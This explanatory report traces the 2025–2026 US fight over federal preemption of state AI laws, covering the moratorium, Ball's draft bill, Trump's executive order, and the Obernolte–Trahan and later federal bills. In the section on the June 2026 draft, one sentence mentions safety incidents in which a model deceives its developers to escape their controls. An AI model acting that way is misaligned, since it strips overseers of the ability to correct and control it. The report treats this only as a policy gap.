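In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), his September testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer argued that the laboratory argument fails when one or two large states in effect set the rules for the whole country. Companies everywhere then have to follow the strictest state. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, says in Nicastro (2025), *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*. Brandeis would have had some sympathy with this objection, since he meant a state's experiments to put only its own citizens at risk. Longe and Barkley applied the objection to SB 1047, which they called "one state dictating terms to 49 others."

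One state's law spreads this way when companies can't afford to leave the state and can't easily make a separate product for it. California easily meets the first condition, with nearly 40 million people and most of the leading AI companies. Whether it meets the second depends on the law. A developer trains one frontier model for the whole country, so if California requires a test before release, users in Ohio get the tested model too, along with any delay. But Colorado's 2024 act dealt with decisions about people in Colorado, so an employer could have offered an appeal to rejected applicants in Denver without offering one in Dallas. A company can also show Maine's chatbot notice only to people in Maine.

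Companies have responded to state privacy laws in different ways. Microsoft extended California's privacy rights to customers across the United States, while many other companies ask people which state they live in before granting a request. A company may well find it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere, but that is a business decision. Congress has a stronger reason to intervene when a company can't confine its compliance to the state that made the rule.

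The argument about large states is therefore strong for frontier models and fairly weak for most of what the moratorium covered. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* makes a stronger argument, because it defends preempting laws on "the design and performance of AI models." Thierer quoted a 1997 article by the law professor Dan Burk, who warned that if the strictest state's rules always prevail, no state can experiment with lighter ones. That would hurt states that want to attract AI developers. But the House moratorium would have stopped nearly all state experiments, including conservative ones, to keep states like California from setting rules for states like Arkansas.

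By September Thierer had offered Congress a narrower option alongside another moratorium. The narrower option would preempt state rules on frontier models and the companies that build them, as well as state requirements for audits and impact assessments meant to detect bias. States could still punish harmful uses of AI under general laws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would oversee frontier safety and help states agree on definitions in areas they still regulated, such as child safety. Thierer argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and the classified information to judge what a powerful model could do. That is a good reason not to let a state decide whether a model is safe to release, but a poor reason to block a law like SB 53, which makes a company publish its own safety plan and follow it.

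Courts probably won't curb California's influence over AI, so if that influence is a problem, Congress will have to deal with it. Thierer told the subcommittee that a state law may be unconstitutional if its burden on interstate commerce substantially outweighs its benefits within the state. But challengers rarely win on that basis. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers elsewhere raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. Frazier, who wrote with Thierer in defense of the moratorium, acknowledged in his House testimony that scholars have doubts about the doctrine against state laws that reach across borders.

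In August, Cochrane and his Heritage colleague Wesley Hodges suggested a compromise between the two camps in *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* (2025). A company would charter its model under one state's law, and other states could not impose conflicting or stricter rules on the subjects the charter covered. If xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, for example, California would have to accept Texas's rules on those subjects. Congress would set minimum protections to prevent a race to the bottom. One state's rules would still apply nationwide, and the company would choose the state. Because companies would have a strong incentive to choose the most lenient state, protection would depend mostly on the federal minimum.

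### Preempting without a replacement

Congress almost certainly has the constitutional power to preempt most state AI laws. But Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* argues that the House version of the moratorium was probably unconstitutional under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution doesn't give to the federal government. The best support for this view is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. The Court held that Congress can regulate people and companies but can't give orders to state legislatures.

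The moratorium was worded as an order to the states, but so is the Airline Deregulation Act. In the same case, the Court explained that the act is valid because it in effect gives airlines a right to set their fares without state interference. The moratorium would have given AI companies a similar right, so most of it would probably have survived in court. It would have been weakest where it blocked state limits on how state agencies use AI, because Congress would have been telling states how to run their own offices.

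Cruz's version raised a different problem because it attached a condition to federal money. Congress can do that, but it has to state the condition clearly, and it can't threaten so much money that states have no real choice. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress had coerced states by threatening the Medicaid funding they already received. Cruz said his text put $500 million at risk and Cantwell said $42 billion, so a state could have argued that the condition was unclear and, if Cantwell was right, coercive.

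The appeals court threw out the FCC's ban on state net neutrality rules because the FCC had given up its own authority over broadband, and an agency can't override states in a field it has no power to regulate. That limit doesn't apply to Congress, which can preempt state rules without replacing them, so whether it should is a question of policy.

Supporters of the moratorium, such as Thierer in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, answered that states could still pass technology-neutral rules, which treat AI like anything else. The Daily Signal's *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook* replies that states would then have to stretch old legal categories or give up on enforcement. How much that matters depends on the harm. A neutral law works well against fraud, which is the same offense with or without AI. But it is hard to write a neutral version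 of Maine's chatbot law, because telling people that they are talking to a chatbot is a duty that only makes sense for AI.

Thierer also pointed out that Congress had preempted state rules in railroads and medical devices. Both precedents support Blackburn's position more than his, because in both industries the federal rule came first and then displaced the state one. Thierer quoted the part of the Federal Railroad Safety Act that calls for national uniformity "to the extent practicable," but the same section lets a state keep its own safety rule until the federal government issues one on that subject. The medical device law blocks state requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them, so it depends on federal requirements existing.

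His other main precedent is the internet of the 1990s, which he said prospered because Congress declined to put it in a "regulatory cage." He has a point, but Congress never broadly barred states from regulating the internet. California passed a data breach law in 2002, every other state had followed by 2018, and the American internet industry still flourished.

Some people wanted a moratorium mainly to give Congress time to write a national law. Polis hoped a pause of several years would do this, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* gives the same rationale. But the Internet Tax Freedom Act shows that a temporary ban can become permanent. Congress passed it in 1998 as a three-year ban on certain state taxes, kept extending it, and made it permanent in 2016. That did little harm, since "no tax" is a complete policy. A permanent ban on state AI laws would leave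 many harms with no specific rule, and companies freed from state laws would have less reason to bargain for federal ones. Leaving states free to legislate doesn't make Congress act either. States had been passing privacy laws for years, and there was still no general federal one.

### Populists and the technology industry

FAI ended its description of the July episode by asking what the defeat meant for "the shaky alliance between 'tech bros' and the Trump Administration." Swarztrauber had been covering this subject for months. In May he had interviewed Mark Meador, a Republican on the Federal Trade Commission, about a conservative "realignment" on antitrust, and a week after the post-mortem he interviewed Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division. Later that summer he was a guest on the podcast Moment of Truth, in an episode titled *Anti-Trust In The AI Age*. According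 to FAI's summary, he and the host discussed whether conservative support for antitrust was a real change of mind or short-term expediency. Neither FAI's summary nor the podcast's own mentions preemption.

The antitrust cases help explain the AI fight. Populist conservatives were happy to see the federal government sue Google. In both fights, most of them supported whichever government would restrain large technology companies, which they distrusted. Many libertarians on the other side, though usually wary of Washington, wanted it to restrain the states. The Washington Examiner's *Federalism doesn’t end with artificial intelligence* asks whether conservatives are being consistent with their principles. Greene arguably was, but most of the others based their view of federalism on their view of regulation.

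Supporters rejected the charge that the moratorium was a gift to Big Tech. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* presented small companies as natural allies of the moratorium. Reason argued that state laws burden startups most, and took Anthropic's calls for regulation as a warning sign. Anthropic did oppose the moratorium, but OpenAI had complained about fifty sets of rules, and an incumbent can object to a cost even if it hurts smaller rivals more. The moratorium would have helped large companies, as the populists said, as well as startups, as its supporters said.

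The alliance survived the Senate vote. On July 23, two weeks after the post-mortem, Trump presented his administration's AI Action Plan and called for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states." The Carnegie Endowment noted that the plan itself endorsed only a more limited version of preemption.

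## From a ban on state laws to a federal standard, November 2025 to December 2026

President Trump took up preemption again on November 18, 2025, in a social media post that demanded one federal standard instead of fifty state regimes. He wrote that China would otherwise "easily catch us" in AI, as quoted in PBS's *Trump considers order to override state regulations on artificial intelligence*. Six days later Swarztrauber released a 53-minute Dynamist interview with Dean Ball, *Trump Calls for Federal AI Standard w/Dean Ball* (2025). Ball had returned to FAI from the White House science office, where he was the main staff drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan.

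FAI wrote in its unsigned description that the summer's ban "came close", though in July it had described the ban's failure as a decisive defeat. It also noted that supporters, who had offered no federal rules in the summer, were now promising some on AI safety and child protection. FAI asked whether Congress could do more than tell states what they can't do, whether the politics had changed since July, and whether the promised safeguards would persuade skeptics. Those were good questions, because most of the conservative objections had been to preemption without a replacement.

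### Ball's terms

Ball had published his own answer, a draft bill called *Be It Enacted*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional on October 2, and FAI posted it on its website. The bill would bar states for three years from enacting AI laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. The ban would apply only to laws aimed at AI developers. A state could still regulate how therapists use chatbots with their patients, but it couldn't make OpenAI redesign ChatGPT for users in distress. General laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would still apply to AI, as would the common law, which Ball trusted to compensate people for actual harm.

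In return, developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce the most serious risks. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a "model specification," a document describing how they intend the model to behave, with an annex on any changes they make for children. Ball used separate thresholds for research spending and usage because some companies might meet only one. Character.AI had a popular companion chatbot but probably a modest research budget, while Safe Superintelligence was spending large sums and planned to release no product until it had built superintelligence.

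This was a much better offer than the summer's. The preemption would expire after three years, returning the states' powers, while the federal disclosure duties would remain. The offer was weakest on child protection, the issue that mattered most to the senators who had defeated the moratorium. It would require companies to disclose any special measures they take for children, without requiring them to take any. Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act would require much more of platforms than disclosure.

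Ball acknowledged that it's hard to know what to preempt before deciding what the rules should be. He still thought that the number and variety of state laws would slow the technology down, even if the laws never conflicted, and that leaving the matter to the states was an enormous gamble.

Critics of state regulation also disagreed about what a federal standard should cover. In October, Swarztrauber had interviewed Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz about California's SB 53. According to The Dynamist's description, they argued that lawmakers should regulate the misuse of AI rather than its development, and that thresholds based on computing power or training costs fail to protect small companies. Ball's bill, by contrast, would place its federal duties on developers and leave states to police many of the uses. Ball wrote the proposal while he was at FAI. He later went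 to work for OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

### The defense bill

Alvarez (2025) recounted in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that House Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Fox News that they wanted to prevent "regulatory chaos." Members often use the defense bill to carry measures that would struggle to pass alone. The Byrd rule doesn't apply to it, but neither does the simple-majority procedure, so with 53 Republican senators, supporters needed at least seven Democrats, and more if any Republicans defected. Supporters also hadn't published a text, so skeptics had only a promise of safeguards to judge.

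The attempt failed within weeks. In early December, Scalise said leaders would look for another bill to include preemption in, and Congress passed the defense bill without it.

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, was among the most prominent Republican opponents. He accepted that Congress could in theory override state AI laws, but objected that it only wanted to stop the states from acting and hadn't proposed a coherent set of rules of its own. He had also just announced a citizens' bill of rights for AI in Florida. WNYC's *Trump's Effort to Ban State AI Laws* cited this alongside Trump's plans as an example of the issue's odd politics. Like the governors who signed the summer's letter, DeSantis had state power to protect, but he also had a policy he wanted to use it for.

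The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* also called for Congress to pass federal standards before considering preemption. Trump said America would lose its lead to China without preemption. Heritage replied that preemption without standards would "hollow out America's technological future," because people won't adopt systems they don't trust.

### What an executive order can do

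With Congress deadlocked, Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and to withhold leftover BEAD broadband money from the states that had them. It directed two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to draft a preemption law for Congress that would not preempt state child safety laws.

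An order to federal agencies can't void a state statute by itself. No act of Congress gave the president power over state AI laws, so each part of the order depended on some other authority. The task force would have to convince a judge that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal statute. But there was still no general federal AI statute, and challenges based on interstate commerce rarely succeed. The broadband condition revived Cruz's tactic without the vote by Congress that had made it legally plausible. The law that created BEAD doesn't mention AI, and an agency can't freely add conditions to money that Congress has appropriated.

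The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission, now led by Swarztrauber's former boss Brendan Carr, to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The FCC had lost its ban on state net neutrality rules over the same question of authority. The agency regulates communications by wire and radio, and it isn't clear that training an AI model counts as either, even if customers reach the model over the internet.

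The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed each of these moves since December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it holds that neither the president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. EPIC is right about the president, but agencies can preempt state rules where Congress has given them authority, as the FCC did when it limited what cities could charge for antenna sites. So far Congress hasn't given any agency such authority over AI in general.

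The order could still discourage states from legislating. A legislature may drop a bill because it doesn't want a lawsuit or can't risk losing the broadband money, even if the state would probably win in court. That may be part of why Colorado replaced its AI act.

Some of Trump's allies wanted to target fewer state laws. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, supported action against state laws that make models alter truthful answers. But it argued that a transparency law doesn't dictate what a model may say, and that a federal standard should preserve or strengthen such rules. By that reasoning, California could keep most of SB 53, at least until there was a federal equivalent. In *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Kraus discussed the wider split between Silicon Valley Republicans and MAGA populists.

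Swarztrauber returned to the subject in his year-end episode on December 23, with his colleagues Luke Hogg and Josh Levine. According to The Dynamist's episode description, states "rushed to fill the vacuum" on AI and privacy while the White House threatened to preempt them. The word "vacuum" implies that Congress is partly responsible, and "rushed" is unflattering to the states.

### The March 2026 framework

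The White House published its recommendations to Congress on March 20, 2026. A speaker on a Consumer Finance Monitor podcast (2026) described them as very broad preemption with "very little in the way of federal policy," and pointed out that they would have no effect unless Congress passed them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026) disagreed with that emphasis, noting that five of the recommendations' seven parts asked for new federal action on subjects including child safety, fraud and intellectual property.

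Both descriptions are accurate. The document covered seven subjects in three pages, less than half a page each. That is enough space for preemption, since Congress can void a class of state laws in one sentence. A duty on companies takes longer to write because Congress has to decide who owes it, what counts as a breach, and who enforces it. Skeptics can't compare what they would lose with what they would get if the framework doesn't settle these questions.

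### Swarztrauber's new podcast

Swarztrauber had left The Dynamist by May 20, 2026, when he launched The Center Edge. The Digital Progress Institute, a Washington think tank that describes itself as bipartisan, sponsors it, and Swarztrauber is a senior fellow there. In his short opening monologue, *Introducing The Center Edge*, he says that fights in Washington are resolved only when enough people in the middle "can agree on something specific enough to actually move." His examples include AI policy, antitrust, spectrum auctions and children's online safety.

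The "edge" in the title refers to extreme cases and exaggerated warnings. Swarztrauber's examples include claims that repealing net neutrality would kill the internet and that age verification leads to authoritarian digital ID. He says his favorite is the warning that "China wins and America loses" if Washington "does or does not do" exactly what the speaker wants. He says such arguments aren't always wrong, but that they are "almost always exaggerated" and that the exaggeration is political.

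Trump's post closely fits that description, and so does some of Cruz's case for the moratorium. But Swarztrauber doesn't mention preemption or either man. The words "does or does not" also cover people on both sides of a dispute, and Heritage had cited China in arguing against preemption. Swarztrauber was criticizing a way of arguing, and someone who favors a federal standard could agree with him.

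None of the show's first three episodes is about preemption, but the May 27 episode comes closest. Swarztrauber talks with John Ehrett, formerly Hawley's chief counsel, and Brad Littlejohn of the conservative think tank American Compass about whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. AI companies have argued that it does, against families who blame chatbots for a relative's suicide. According to The Center Edge's description, technology companies have often defeated state laws on similar grounds. Preemption would move power from the states to Congress, but a broad ruling that chatbot output is protected speech would limit the power of both.

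### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

By then the Trump administration was taking AI risks more seriously. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Until then, he writes, officials had mostly dealt with AI safety by trying to preempt state laws on it.

On June 4, two weeks after Swarztrauber's monologue, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the draft was 269 pages long and that its sponsors asked for feedback. He also cites a survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.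 The result suggests support for regulation but doesn't show whether people wanted it from Congress or from their states.

The draft would have preempted state regulation of how companies develop AI models for three years, the same period as Ball's proposal. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that it could displace three state laws on frontier developers. States could still regulate AI after its release and enforce laws of general applicability, so most rules on companion bots and commercial chatbots would survive, probably including Maine's chatbot law.

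In return, according to ArcaMax, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in SB 53, would have to publish a safety framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft's definitions with those in California's law and New York's RAISE Act. The federal version went further in some ways, because a reportable safety incident didn't need to have hurt anyone and a catastrophic risk didn't need to come from a single event. But it left out incidents in which a model deceives its developers to escape their controls, and it entirely exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less.

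That revenue floor would have exempted Safe Superintelligence, Ball's example of a company the public ought to know about, because it has no product to sell and so presumably little revenue. SB 53 would cover such a company if it trained a large enough model, and require it to report serious incidents. For three years, the federal draft would probably have stopped California from imposing such requirements. Ball had avoided the problem by counting research spending instead of revenue.

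Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption. He told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts," which is a useful test. He added that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection, but that objection is weaker if DLA Piper is right that most of those laws would have remained in force. Preemption would probably have done more harm by blocking laws that states hadn't written yet. If a new danger in training methods had emerged in 2027, a state could have done little about it until the three years were up.

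Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but judged that, as written, its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing. Jung (2026) wrote from a more market-friendly position at TechFreedom, where Swarztrauber once worked. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung agreed that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

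### From less preemption to none

The sponsors responded to the criticism with a narrower proposal. On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In its newsletter, the Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill and explained that it would override new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. States would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI. The bill therefore limited preemption mostly to frontier models, where the argument about large states is strongest.

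The bill then stalled along with the others. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved eleven AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. On September 16 a coalition wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, whose signers ranged from Public Citizen on the left to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signers said that summer's AI incidents made action urgent, and they warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

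Another draft circulated in October. It would let courts block a model for 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Its threshold was 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's, but it also included a $500 million revenue test. One of the main questions was again which state frontier laws would remain in force.

By December 2026, the main federal proposals would no longer override stricter state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* on December 4. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and the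 Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

Hashim and colleagues called the absence of preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." Leaving it out may also make the bills harder to pass. The June draft offered federal duties to people worried about AI and relief from state laws to people worried about the patchwork. A company that opposes SB 53 gains little from a federal law that leaves SB 53 in place and adds a second regulator. Obernolte, who co-led the July bill, is not formally on the December version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

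A bipartisan law also needn't be moderate. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* describes two possible coalitions. One joins progressives such as Bernie Sanders with populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon, and would favor strict limits on AI companies. The other, which the center prefers, joins members of both parties who want AI adopted quickly with some safeguards. Swarztrauber's rule that policy needs a specific bipartisan agreement is consistent with either coalition and doesn't predict which will win. Of the three December proposals, the only one with sponsors from both parties is also the strictest.

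Democrats will control Congress from January, so Republicans who want to override state laws will need more Democratic votes than they did in 2025. The states are still legislating. On December 2, a year after Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate debated it on a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).
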